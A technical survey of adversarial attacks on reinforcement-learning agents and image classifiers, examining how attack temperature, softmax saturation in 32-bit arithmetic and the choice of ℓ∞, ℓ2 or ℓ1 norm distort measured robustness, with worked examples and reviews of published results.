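Multiplying the rewards by c is therefore equivalent to dividing the attack temperature by c. Suppose the logits at observation A are Q-values and every reward is halved. The gaps become 0.5 and 1, and the gradients also halve, so the same perturbations change the action. But an attack at T = 1 now behaves like one at T = 2 in the original game, and it fails. An evaluator might conclude that the agent trained on smaller rewards was more robust, although the two agents have the same weaknesses.

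Only differences between Q-values matter, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the softmax unchanged. The original DQN reduced differences in scale between games by clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 during training. Clipping does not make the gaps between Q-values equal across games, because they also depend on how often rewards arrive and how much a single wrong action lowers the return. Part of the difference that Huang and colleagues saw between games could therefore come from the attack. This possibility follows from the algebra, but nobody appears to have measured the size of the effect.

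For an A3C or PPO agent, T = 1 has a clearer meaning, because the softmax then gives the agent's actual action probabilities. But if the agent always takes its most probable action during evaluation, there is no special reason to choose T = 1.

Some defences deliberately change the scale of the logits. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies a classifier's logits by a random positive number m, which is equivalent to using a temperature of 1/m. Black-box attackers who search using the reported scores can then no longer tell whether a score changed because of their perturbation or because of m. The scaling doesn't change the order of the classes or which perturbations would change the top class.

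An attacker can remove the effect of scale by first dividing the Q-values by the action gap at the true observation. But observations A and C both have an action gap of 1 and need different temperatures, so no fixed temperature works for every observation even after this rescaling.

### What experiments on the attack temperature found

A search found no experiments that vary the attack temperature on a policy. The 2026 benchmark by Mohan and colleagues covers 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence at five budgets, but does not vary the temperature.

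Two attacks on policies use a temperature for a purpose other than setting the attack's direction. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use it to decide when to attack a DQN. They apply a softmax to the Q-values, subtract the lowest probability from the highest, and attack only if the difference reaches a threshold. With Q-value gaps of 1 and 2, as at observation A, the difference is 0.58 at T = 1 but only 0.07 at T = 10. The temperature therefore changes how often the attacker acts, and at a fixed temperature the same threshold is harder to reach in games with smaller reward scales.

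*Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) uses a temperature to choose among perturbations, without using a gradient. The attacker samples several altered observations, estimates the Q-value of the action the policy would take in response to each, and favours observations with low values. As the temperature approaches zero, the attacker always chooses the sampled observation with the lowest estimate.

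The evidence on attack temperature comes from image classifiers rather than reinforcement-learning policies. Zhang, Benz and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with 20 gradient steps and a budget of 16/255, then recorded where the true class ranked among 1,000 classes. The true class fell much further at higher temperatures, with an average rank of 77 at T = 0.01, 753 at T = 1 and almost 1,000 at T = 8.

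A DQN attacker gains nothing from that, because the agent changes its action as soon as the preferred one drops to second place. By this simpler standard, cross-entropy at T = 1, the margin loss and relative cross-entropy did equally well in the paper's main comparison, changing the label on every image. In the first few steps, however, cross-entropy at T = 1 changed the label more often than relative cross-entropy, which suggests that a very high temperature is a poor choice for a one-step attack like FGSM.

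Other work on classifiers gives opposite advice about whether to raise or lower the temperature. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) raises it for targeted transfer attacks. Once the network used to compute the perturbation strongly favours the target class, the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy becomes small. A higher T keeps the logit margin growing, which makes the perturbation more likely to work on another network. The paper also tries setting the logit scale from the current margin instead of fixing T.

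*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) tests a defence that weights training images by how close they lie to a class boundary. Multiplying the logits by 10 while crafting the attack, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature to T = 0.1, made PGD much more effective against this defence. The paper attributes the improvement to stronger gradients. In exact arithmetic, lengthening a gradient doesn't change a sign step, so the improvement must have come from a better direction or from gradients that had previously rounded to zero.

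### Does a high training temperature make a network robust?

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) report in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* a large gain in robustness from changing the temperature during training rather than during the attack. They trained image classifiers at eight temperatures from 0.1 to 100, then attacked all of them at a temperature of 1, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. They used two attacks, 20-step PGD and one based on Carlini and Wagner's method. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images (small photographs in ten classes) that ResNet50, a convolutional network, classified correctly.

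| Training temperature | No attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.05 | 0 | 27.79 |
| 1 | 94.26 | 0 | 19.19 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 | 39.79 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 | 43.35 |
| 50 | 94.92 | 93.04 | 36.13 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 94.29 | 37.32 |

Under PGD, accuracy rises from almost zero at a training temperature of 10 to over 90% at 30. A transformer's accuracy also rises, from 0% at a temperature of 1 to 97.75% at 50.

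Most of this gain is probably not real. A network's robustness is its accuracy under the strongest attack, and at a training temperature of 50 the Carlini–Wagner attack causes errors on most of the images that the network still classifies correctly under PGD. The true accuracy under attack is therefore at most 36.13%. It may be much lower, because this version of the Carlini–Wagner attack is not especially strong. On the ordinary network, it leaves 19.19% of the images correctly classified, while PGD leaves none. Xuan and colleagues say that the robustness does not extend to targeted attacks.

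They argue that attacking at a temperature of 1 avoids weakening the gradients. But a network trained at a temperature of 50 learns logits scaled to be divided by 50, and an attack at 1 leaves them undivided. Suppose such a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 at its training temperature and splits the rest equally among nine other classes. The correct class's logit is then about 340 higher than the others. At a temperature of 1, each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁸, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no gradient to follow.

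Xuan and colleagues offer a different explanation. They found that high training temperatures place an image at nearly equal distances from all the wrong classes, so an untargeted gradient points toward all of them at once and has no clear direction. They add that the gradient is also small, which is hard to reconcile with their argument for attacking at a temperature of 1. Even if they are right about the direction, this would only show that the attack chooses a poor direction, as it does at observation A with a high T, not that the network has no damaging perturbations nearby. They also found that PGD barely changed the logits of these networks, which fits either explanation.

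Repeating PGD with the logits divided by the training temperature would help to show whether the original attack failed because it lost its gradient or because it followed a poor direction. If accuracy collapsed, the original attack had lost its gradient. If accuracy held up, running targeted PGD towards each wrong class would show whether the direction was the problem.

Defensive distillation, an earlier defence, had a similar problem. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) describes it as training a second network on the softmax outputs of a first one, using a high temperature. Carlini and Wagner broke this defence, and *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites their result as showing that it gives a false sense of robustness. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* still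 includes distillation among the defences it reviews for policies.

Xuan and colleagues report a smaller gain that is easier to believe. They combined a high training temperature with adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked images. Raising the temperature from 1 to 50 increased accuracy under PGD from 42.63% to 48.61% and lowered accuracy without an attack from 85.67% to 83.75%. They used the high temperature only in the loss on clean images and kept it at 1 for attacked images, which should keep the logits on a scale that the attack can handle. They call the experiment preliminary and report results only for PGD.

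All of these results concern image classifiers. A DQN can have the same problem even if no one chose a training temperature, because the rewards set the scale of its Q-values. If the rewards are large enough to put the Q-values hundreds of points apart, T = 1 is also far too low a temperature for attacking that network.

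## When does the softmax leave the attack without a usable gradient?

When one action's logit is far above the others, the softmax gives that action a probability very close to 1, and the loss −log pₖ becomes almost flat. This is called saturation. It can make FGSM fail because rounding errors can point the step in the wrong direction or remove it. With exact arithmetic, saturation would not matter to FGSM, because a sign step ignores the gradient's length.

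### Two limits in 32-bit arithmetic

Most neural networks use 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. The softmax needs numbers close to 0 and numbers close to 1. Near 0, this format can represent numbers as small as 10⁻³⁸ (or 10⁻⁴⁵ with fewer digits), but near 1 it is much coarser, and 1 + 10⁻⁸ rounds to exactly 1.

Take a policy with two actions, and let d be the action gap divided by the attack temperature T. To avoid overflow, standard software subtracts the top logit from both logits before taking exponentials. The top action's exponential is then 1 and the rival's is e^(−d), so

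p_top = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) and p_rival = e^(−d)/(1 + e^(−d)).

The gradient of the attacker's loss has one term for each action:

∇J = (1/T) × [(p_top − 1)∇z_top + p_rival∇z_rival].

In exact arithmetic, p_top − 1 equals −p_rival, so the two terms carry equal weight. In 32-bit arithmetic, the top action's term reaches zero first. Once d passes 16.6, e^(−d) is less than 6 × 10⁻⁸ and the sum 1 + e^(−d) rounds to 1, so p_top is exactly 1 and the top action's term is zero. The rival's term stays nonzero for much larger d, because its numerator is e^(−d) alone, without the added 1. It vanishes only when e^(−d) is too small to store. This happens at a d of about 87 if the hardware rounds subnormal numbers (very small values stored with fewer digits) to zero, or about 103 if it keeps them.

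| Action gap divided by T | Top action's term | Rival's term | FGSM step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 16.6 | present | present | follows the loss |
| 16.6 to about 87 or 103 | zero | present | may go the wrong way |
| Above that | zero | zero | none |

In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) analyse the same error in training, where it causes sudden jumps in the loss. They put the lower limit at 5.5 for bf16, a 16-bit format, and at 36.7 for 64-bit arithmetic. With logits of 9, −9 and −9, the standard functions they tested return exactly zero for both the loss and the top logit's gradient.

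With several competing actions, the lower limit depends on the sum of the exponentials of their logits. If the 17 other actions in an 18-action Atari game all had the same logit, the top action's term would stay nonzero up to a logit gap of about 19.5.

### A step that widens the gap

Suppose the gap is 20, T is 1, and the logits have the gradients

∇z_top = (3, 0.5) and ∇z_rival = (1, 1).

The inputs cover a wide range, and the attacker may move each by 10. The rival action's probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the true gradient is 2 × 10⁻⁹ times (−2, 0.5). Its signs are (−, +), so the attack lowers the first input by 10 and raises the second by 10. This lowers the top logit by 25 and leaves the rival's unchanged. The gap between them goes from 20 to −5, so the action changes.

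The computer has lost the top action's term, so it computes a gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁹ times (1, 1), with signs (+, +). The step raises the rival's logit by 20 but the top logit by 35, so the gap between them grows to 35. An evaluator would see a nonzero gradient, a full-size perturbation and an unchanged action, the same results a robust policy would give.

PGD doesn't correct the error here because each step widens the gap, so the next gradient has the same error. A random start helps only if it lands at a point where the gap is below 16.6.

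The remaining term still gives the right signs if the input changes that raise the rival's logit also lower the top one. DQNs are probably more prone to wrong signs, because the Q-values at one observation tend to rise and fall together. Without the top action's term, the attack may mostly raise all the Q-values by making the whole situation look better, which doesn't change the ranking of the actions.

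Past the upper limit, both terms are zero, and because the sign of zero is zero, FGSM returns the clean observation. The limit is approximate because backpropagation multiplies the small number by the weights of each layer, and the product can become too small to store before the probability does. The loss becomes exactly zero earlier, as soon as the top action's term disappears, so a zero loss serves as a warning.

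A targeted attack mostly avoids this problem. Before it succeeds, the target action t has a probability near 0, and the gradient of −log pₜ is close to (1/T)(∇z_top − ∇zₜ), which isn't small. This holds only if the program computes the log-probability directly from the logits, because a program that computes pₜ first can end up taking the logarithm of zero.

### Defensive distillation

Saturation once made defensive distillation look very effective. The distilled network trains at a high temperature but runs at a temperature of 1. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) tested the defence on a classifier of handwritten digits. FGSM with ε = 0.3 fooled the ordinary network on 88.03% of images, but fooled a network distilled at a temperature of 100 on fewer than 1.5%.

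Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that defensive distillation worked by enlarging the logits, which are no longer scaled down once the temperature returns to 1. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to an average of 5.8 in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one.

They then modified JSMA, an attack that changes only the most influential pixels. The original version succeeded on 0.45% of images against the distilled network. After they divided the logits by 100 before the softmax and made two smaller changes, the attack produced the label they wanted on 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against the ordinary network. Because they had tuned the changes to distilled networks, the comparison doesn't show that distillation made the network more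 vulnerable, but distillation had clearly not made it safe.

This explanation does not fully account for FGSM's failure. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner report that FGSM still failed when they divided the logits by the distillation temperature, and that they could not explain why. Their own attacks, which use the margin loss, succeeded on every image. The loss may curve too sharply near the image for FGSM's single long step to work. Restoring a nonzero gradient is therefore not always enough for an attack to succeed.

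Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that optimisation attacks got past the original defence because of gradient masking. Under gradient masking, damaging perturbations exist but the gradients don't lead to them. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. They tested it only on handwritten digits and call the evaluation preliminary.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, later isolated the effect of scale by lowering the softmax temperature of a trained film-review classifier at test time. This doesn't change the classifier's decision on any text, so its accuracy without an attack stayed at 88.96%. Its accuracy under a word-replacement attack rose from 20.42% to 59.29%. That attack searches using the output probabilities, so saturation can hide useful scores as well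 as gradients. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared once the attacker recalibrated the temperature.

Raina and colleagues also found that overconfidence can arise by accident. Normalising the gradients during training raised the classifier's average confidence from 97.08% to 99.96% and its accuracy under the same attack to 53.03%.

### How much do floating-point errors change the measured robustness?

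Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined an image classifier with unusually large logits. They ran 100 steps of PGD with the original logits and with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved very little. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

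In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023), Yu and Xu measured the gap between the two highest logits in this network, which its designers had trained with neural level sets. On most images the gap was between about 5,000 and 25,000. Yu and Xu distinguish gaps above a limit (103.28 in 32-bit arithmetic), where the gradient underflows to zero, from gaps below it, where rounding makes the gradient slightly inaccurate. This division leaves out the range from 16.6 to 103, where the top term is missing. The number 16.64 does appear in the paper, but as the underflow limit of 16-bit arithmetic. It matches the 32-bit rounding limit because both depend on 2⁻²⁴.

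Their remedy is a loss called MIFPE, short for "minimizing the impact of floating-point errors". It divides all the logits by the current gap before the softmax, so the rescaled gap is always 1, and treats the divisor as a constant when differentiating. In a DQN attack, this would mean setting T to the action gap and updating it at every step.

The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that three of their networks classified correctly. Each attack took 100 steps with a budget of about 8/255, and the last column comes from an ensemble of attacks with at least 4,900 steps.

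| Training method | Typical gap | No attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | thousands | 81.30 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.06 | 39.77 |
| TRADES | below 10 | 84.92 | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.22 | 53.08 |
| Hypersphere embedding | below 1 | 85.14 | 61.43 | 55.35 | 56.21 | 53.85 | 53.74 |

For the first network, saturation accounts for nearly all of the apparent robustness. Any loss that avoids saturation does far better than cross-entropy, and the margin loss works as well as MIFPE. Yu and Xu also report FGSM results of 79.83% with ordinary cross-entropy and 49.76% with MIFPE. They attribute these results to the TRADES network in their caption, but the PGD figures given with them match those for the neural-level-sets network.

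The other two networks have gaps far below 16.6, so neither term of the gradient disappears. Yu and Xu also attribute the smaller gains on these networks to rounding, but their own test of numerical precision makes that doubtful. On the TRADES network, PGD gave almost the same result in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit, so if they had weakened the attack, the higher precision should have improved it noticeably. When Yu and Xu varied the rescaled gap, the attack's strength followed a similar pattern at all three precisions, except that the point at which it failed completely differed.

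A more likely explanation is that rescaling changes the attack temperature, and so changes how the gradient divides its weight among the wrong classes. This would also explain the third network, where the gaps are below 1, so a temperature of 1 is relatively high and spreads the weight almost evenly. Another of their experiments is consistent with this: when they scaled the logits so that only the n highest-ranked classes kept a nonzero probability, the attack grew stronger as n increased. But this scaling also changes the temperature, so the experiment can't show that the larger number of classes made the attack stronger.

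### Choosing the scale from theory

MIFPE's rescaled gap of 1 came from experiments. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to derive the best value, t*. They bound the rounding error relative to the size of the useful part of the gradient, then choose the scale that minimizes this bound. The best value depends on whether the attack is targeted and whether it has already succeeded.

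- For an untargeted attack that hasn't yet succeeded, the useful part is proportional to t(1 − p_top), where t is the rescaled gap. A larger t enlarges the first factor but shrinks the second. With two classes the best value is about 1.28, not far from MIFPE's 1.
- For an untargeted attack that has succeeded, the bound keeps falling as t grows. They use the largest t that keeps the original class's probability from underflowing, and never less than 1.
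- For a targeted attack that hasn't yet succeeded, they apply the same rule to the target class.
- For a targeted attack that has succeeded, the calculation is the same as for an untargeted attack that hasn't.

The new loss recomputes t* before every step. It improves on MIFPE by about 0.1 percentage points or less on most networks. On the neural-level-sets network, accuracy falls from 40.15% to 40.12%, a difference of three images in 10,000. On two ImageNet networks, the new loss does slightly worse. The experiments use a single random seed and only untargeted attacks, so they provide little evidence that recomputing t* matters, and none for targeted attacks.

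They also show that problems other than arithmetic can mislead an evaluator. One CIFAR-10 network keeps 47.05% accuracy under the new loss but only 39.76% under the larger ensemble of attacks, a gap of about seven points that better scaling did not close.

### Which remedies cure which fault?

A remedy for saturation has to keep the top action's term and prevent the whole gradient from vanishing. A remedy that does both may still divide the weight badly among the rival actions. We can test for this with observations A, B and C from the discussion of temperature, because a successful perturbation exists at all three. The table assumes one sign step, a temperature of 1 for losses that have a temperature, and a single close rival for the two limits.

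| Method | Top term lost above a gap of | Gradient zero above a gap of | Changes the action at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 32-bit | 16.6 | about 87 or 103 | A, B |
| Cross-entropy, 64-bit | 36.7 | about 708 or 744 | A, B |
| Cross-entropy with Barron and colleagues' fix, 32-bit | no separate limit | about 87 or 103 | A, B |
| Cross-entropy after dividing by the action gap | no limit | no limit | A, B |
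| Margin loss | no limit | no limit | A |
| DLR loss | no limit | no limit | A |
| Each rival in turn | no limit | no limit | A, B, C |

64-bit arithmetic raises both limits but is slower, and it would not help against a gap of 5,000. The whole backward pass has to run in 64 bits, because converting a gradient of 10⁻⁶⁰ to 32 bits turns it into zero.

Barron and colleagues compute the loss using only the differences between the other logits and the label's logit, with log1p, a standard function that computes log(1 + x) accurately for very small x. The top logit's gradient then equals minus the sum of the other logits' gradients, so it stays nonzero as long as any of theirs does. Barron and colleagues designed this method for training and didn't test it in attacks, but the attacker's loss has the same formula. In the example with a gap of 20, the method would restore the correct signs.

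Dividing by the action gap removes both limits and the dependence on reward scale, but it doesn't determine the weights and still fails at C. It also needs a small safeguard against dividing by zero when two actions tie.

*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) instead divides the logits by the largest absolute logit and multiplies them by an adjustable constant. On a classifier whose logits were all close to zero, this alone reduced accuracy under attack from 52.34% to 18.29%. Logits that small are the opposite extreme from saturation, so the gain probably comes from better weighting of the wrong classes.

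Their method suits a DQN less well. Dividing Q-values of 100, 99 and 98 by the largest gives 1, 0.99 and 0.98, so the gaps almost disappear unless the attacker picks a large constant. Adding the same amount to every Q-value also changes this loss, even though it leaves the policy unchanged. Dividing by the action gap instead avoids that problem.

The margin loss keeps its gradient however large the gap, because it skips the softmax. Croce and Hein point out that its value still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle mask its gradient too. They designed the DLR loss to be unaffected by both scaling and shifting. When the label's action is on top, it is

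DLR = −(z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest logits. It lies between −1 and 0, and reaches 0 when the top two actions tie. Across the classifiers they tested, the margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better.

DLR needs at least three logits, so it cannot attack a policy with two actions, such as one that pushes a cart left or right. Its targeted version needs at least four. With three actions, lowering the third logit increases the denominator and brings the loss closer to 0, so the attack may use part of its budget to suppress an action that would have been easier to reach. This is why DLR fails at B and C.

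Only the attack on each rival in turn cures both faults, because it uses neither probabilities nor weights.

### Did saturation protect a DQN during training?

One early result on policies looks like saturation. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, trained a DQN on a version of Pong with three actions and saved copies of the network at regular intervals. They attacked each copy on 100 observations from the agent's memory, trying to make it choose a random action other than the one it preferred. With a fixed perturbation limit, FGSM's success rate fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 training observations, while JSMA succeeded every time.

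Growing Q-values could produce this pattern. The gaps between Q-values might have widened during training until the softmax saturated and FGSM lost its gradient. The original JSMA differentiates the logits without using the softmax, so it would have kept working.

The size of the rewards makes this unlikely. The agent received 1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one and 0 otherwise. A single wrong move can at worst turn a won point into a lost one, a difference of 2, and should have little effect on later points. If the Q-values were roughly accurate, the action gap would seldom have been much above 2. At a temperature of 1, each of the two rival actions would then have a probability of around 0.1 or more. For the gap to reach 16.6, the Q-values would have had to overstate it about eightfold. Their attack was also targeted, and a targeted cross-entropy attack computed from the logits keeps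 its gradient until it succeeds.

Growing gaps between Q-values might still explain the decline without any rounding. Early in training, a DQN's Q-values for different actions are often nearly equal, so a tiny perturbation can reorder them. If the gaps later grow faster than the gradients, a perturbation of fixed size will change the action less often, and the later networks will be more robust to small perturbations. JSMA can keep altering pixels over many steps until the action changes or it reaches its limit. Behzadan and Munir cap the size of every perturbation in their threat model, but they do not say how tight the cap on JSMA was in this test. Greater curvature in the network's function could also make FGSM's single step fail without making the network any safer.

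These explanations are all conjecture. Behzadan and Munir report no Q-values or action gaps, do not state which loss FGSM used, and offer no cause for the decline. Someone repeating the experiment could record the action gap at each saved copy and attack that copy with both FGSM and PGD, using the difference between two Q-values as the loss. If FGSM's success stopped falling, the original loss caused the decline. If only PGD kept succeeding, curvature would be the likelier cause.

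Saturation is more likely where rewards are large. A DQN trained on raw Atari scores, which can reach tens of thousands in RoadRunner, could easily have gaps above 16.6. A DQN that lands a simulated spacecraft could too, because returns run into the hundreds and a wrong action close to the ground can lose much of that. The actor's outputs in A3C or PPO aren't tied to the reward scale in this way, but the actor can still saturate if training makes it almost certain of one action. At a gap of 16.6, it would take the rival action about once in 17 million decisions.

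## How does the choice of norm change the strength of the attack?

FGSM limits the change to each input separately. With ε = 0.001, it may change all 28,224 values of an Atari observation, each by at most 0.001. This limits the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any input. Huang and colleagues compared this norm with two others. The ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's geometric length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

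### The best step under each norm

Let g be the gradient of the attacker's loss and d the number of inputs. The attacker wants the perturbation δ within the budget that maximizes g·δ, which approximates the rise in the loss.

- **ℓ∞:** The best δ is the FGSM step, ε sign(g).
- **ℓ2:** The product g·δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. The best δ therefore points straight along g.
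- **ℓ1:** Each unit of budget spent on input i raises the loss by |gᵢ|, so the attacker spends everything on the input with the largest gradient.

Comparing norms also requires matching their budgets. Huang and colleagues set each budget to the size, in that norm, of a perturbation that changes each of the d input coordinates by ε. This gives ε in ℓ∞, ε√d in ℓ2 and εd in ℓ1. The table shows the resulting steps for a gradient of (4, 2, 1, 1) and ε = 0.1.

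| Norm | Budget | Formula for the gain | Perturbation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε = 0.1 | ε‖g‖₁ | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.80 |
| ℓ2 | ε√d = 0.2 | ε√d‖g‖₂ | (0.17, 0.09, 0.04, 0.04) | 0.94 |
| ℓ1 | εd = 0.4 | εd‖g‖∞ | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 1.60 |

For every gradient g, the ℓ1 gain is at least as large as the ℓ2 gain, which is at least as large as the ℓ∞ gain. Divided by εd, the ℓ∞ gain is the mean of the |gᵢ|, the ℓ2 gain is their root mean square and the ℓ1 gain is their maximum. The mean never exceeds the root mean square, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the root mean square never exceeds the maximum, so ‖g‖₁ ≤ √d‖g‖₂ ≤ d‖g‖∞. The three gains are equal only when all the entries of g have the same absolute value.

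The gains differ more when the gradient is spread less evenly across the inputs. If only one Atari input had a nonzero gradient, the ℓ2 gain would be 168 times the ℓ∞ gain, and the ℓ1 gain would be 28,224 times the ℓ∞ gain. If the gradient entries followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the ℓ2 gain would be only about 25% larger than the ℓ∞ gain.

The ordering also holds without the linear approximation. Any perturbation that changes no input by more than ε has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε√d, and any perturbation with that ℓ2 norm has an ℓ1 norm of at most εd. So the ℓ2 attacker can use every perturbation available to the ℓ∞ attacker, and the ℓ1 attacker can use every perturbation available to either. With unlimited computation, the ℓ1 attacker would therefore do at least as well as the other two. This is not guaranteed for a single gradient step, because the step can change one input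 by a large amount, and the loss may not keep the same slope over that distance.

Part of the ℓ1 attack's advantage therefore comes from how the budgets are matched. If all three perturbations had to have the same Euclidean length, 0.2 in the example, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 steps would not change, but the ℓ1 attack could move the first input by only 0.2. Its gain would then be 0.8, the same as FGSM's and less than the ℓ2 step's. Neither way of matching budgets is wrong, but a paper that claims sparse perturbations are stronger needs to state which one it uses.

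Some code computes these steps incorrectly. Korkmaz writes the gradient step for a general norm as ε times the gradient divided by its own ℓp norm. The resulting perturbation has size ε in every norm, but it points in the best direction only in ℓ2. For the same gradient and the budgets in the table, it would yield a gain of 0.55 instead of 0.80 in ℓ∞, and 1.10 instead of 1.60 in ℓ1. An evaluator who used it for ℓ∞ would underestimate the damage the budget allows.

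### What the pixel range does to the ℓ1 attack

The ℓ1 step in the table assumes that the first input can move by 0.4, but a pixel cannot always change that much. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, and a black pixel cannot get darker.

Huang and colleagues rank the inputs by gradient size and push each in turn to the end of its range until the budget runs out. If the first input in the example starts at 0.9, the attacker can change it by only 0.1 and uses the remaining 0.3 on the second input. The gain is then 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 instead of 1.6.

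FGSM still gains 0.8, since it raises the first input by only 0.1. The ℓ2 step would raise it by 0.17 without clipping. If the program clips that step and does not use the leftover budget on other inputs, the gain falls to 0.66, below FGSM's. Clipping can therefore change which norm gives the stronger attack, even when the network is linear.

FGSM can weaken more than the ℓ1 attack when many pixels are already at the limit of their range, as in a game with a black background. Neither attack can darken a pixel that is already black. FGSM loses the gain from every black pixel where the gradient points towards darker values, while the ℓ1 attack moves on to the next pixel in the ranking.

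### How large are these budgets?

The same ε allows very different changes to an Atari screen and to a short list of sensor readings. The table uses an Atari input of 84 × 84 × 4 values at ε = 0.001 and the eight input numbers of the spacecraft-landing task at ε = 0.05, the largest budget Mohan and colleagues tested.

| Norm | Atari input, ε = 0.001 | Eight-number state, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | every value by a quarter of a grey level | every number by 0.05 |
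| ℓ2 | one value by 0.17, or more values by less | one number by 0.14, or more numbers by less |
| ℓ1 | about 28 values from black to white | one number by 0.4, or more numbers by less |

Twenty-eight values are 0.1% of the Atari input, but they are enough to draw a small object, because they can cover 28 pixels of the newest frame or seven pixels in all four frames. In Pong, Huang and colleagues show an ℓ1 perturbation that draws a fake ball below the real one. The DQN moves to meet the fake ball and loses the point. Such a perturbation also survives storage at 8 bits per pixel, unlike a change of a quarter of a grey level.

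If the gradient's entries followed a normal distribution and the 28 best values could all move by a full 1, the ℓ1 attack would gain about 4.5 times as much as FGSM. On the eight-number state, the ℓ1 attack cannot move even one coordinate by 0.5, and it can gain at most eight times as much as FGSM because there are only eight inputs. A result about sparse attacks on Atari agents is therefore weak evidence about agents with small inputs.

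### Why mixed units need scaling

A robot's observation combines quantities measured in different units, unlike an image, whose pixels all measure the same thing on the same scale. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the eleven inputs are a height, several angles, and several linear and angular velocities. A budget of 0.1 in every coordinate would allow an error of 10 centimetres in the height and about 6 degrees in each angle, and these errors need not be equally large.

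Changing an input's units changes the attack, even though the policy stays the same. If the first input in the earlier example is a height in metres, expressing it in centimetres makes its value 100 times larger and its gradient 100 times smaller, so the gradient changes from (4, 2, 1, 1) to (0.04, 2, 1, 1). With the same ε, the gains fall to 0.40 in ℓ∞, 0.49 in ℓ2 and 0.80 in ℓ1. The ℓ1 attacker also switches to the second input, because a budget of 0.4 can now change the height by only 4 millimetres.

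Evaluators deal with this by normalising the inputs, usually by subtracting each input's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A budget of 0.05 then allows each input to change by up to a twentieth of its standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues apply the ℓ∞ limit to normalised states in their robot tasks. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) uses the normalisation that comes with pretrained PPO agents, then attacks the agents with ten steps of PGD.

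Normalising puts the inputs on a common scale, but the policy can still be more sensitive to some than to others. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, added the same constant to one of Hopper's inputs at a time and measured a PPO agent's mean return over 20 episodes. The mean return was 3,548 without a shift, 3,584 with a shift of 0.4 in the torso's angle, and 415 with the same shift in the torso's angular velocity. The most sensitive input also changed with the size of the shift, and at 0.3 it was the height. They tested only positive constants, so a negative shift might still lower the return for an input where a positive one did not.

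Chen and colleagues propose giving each input its own limit, recalculated at every state. They look for the largest set of perturbations that keeps the loss of return within a chosen tolerance. Finding that set exactly is intractable, so they approximate it by setting smaller limits on the inputs to which the policy's performance is more sensitive. The method shows where a policy is fragile. But because the limits differ between policies, an evaluator cannot rank two policies by how far their returns fall, and would have to compare the sizes of their sets of permitted perturbations instead.

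### What Huang and colleagues found on Atari

In 2017, Huang and colleagues tested the three norms on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents on each game with A3C, TRPO and DQN. All the agents used the original DQN's network design and preprocessing, with pixel brightness scaled to between 0 and 1, so differences between the algorithms cannot come from the architecture.

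For each combination of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept up to three that reached at least 80% of the maximum score over the last ten training iterations. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, had only one qualifying policy. Selecting strong policies suits an attack that uses the policy's own choice as the label.

They then attacked each policy with one gradient step per frame, under each norm and at several values of ε, and averaged the undiscounted return over ten episodes.

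All the policies were vulnerable. The ℓ∞ attack often cut the return by half or more at ε = 0.001, but at equal ε the ℓ1 attack reduced it most, by changing a few pixels a great deal. The ℓ1 perturbations also transferred well to networks trained with other algorithms. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C and TRPO agents, especially to the ℓ∞ attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

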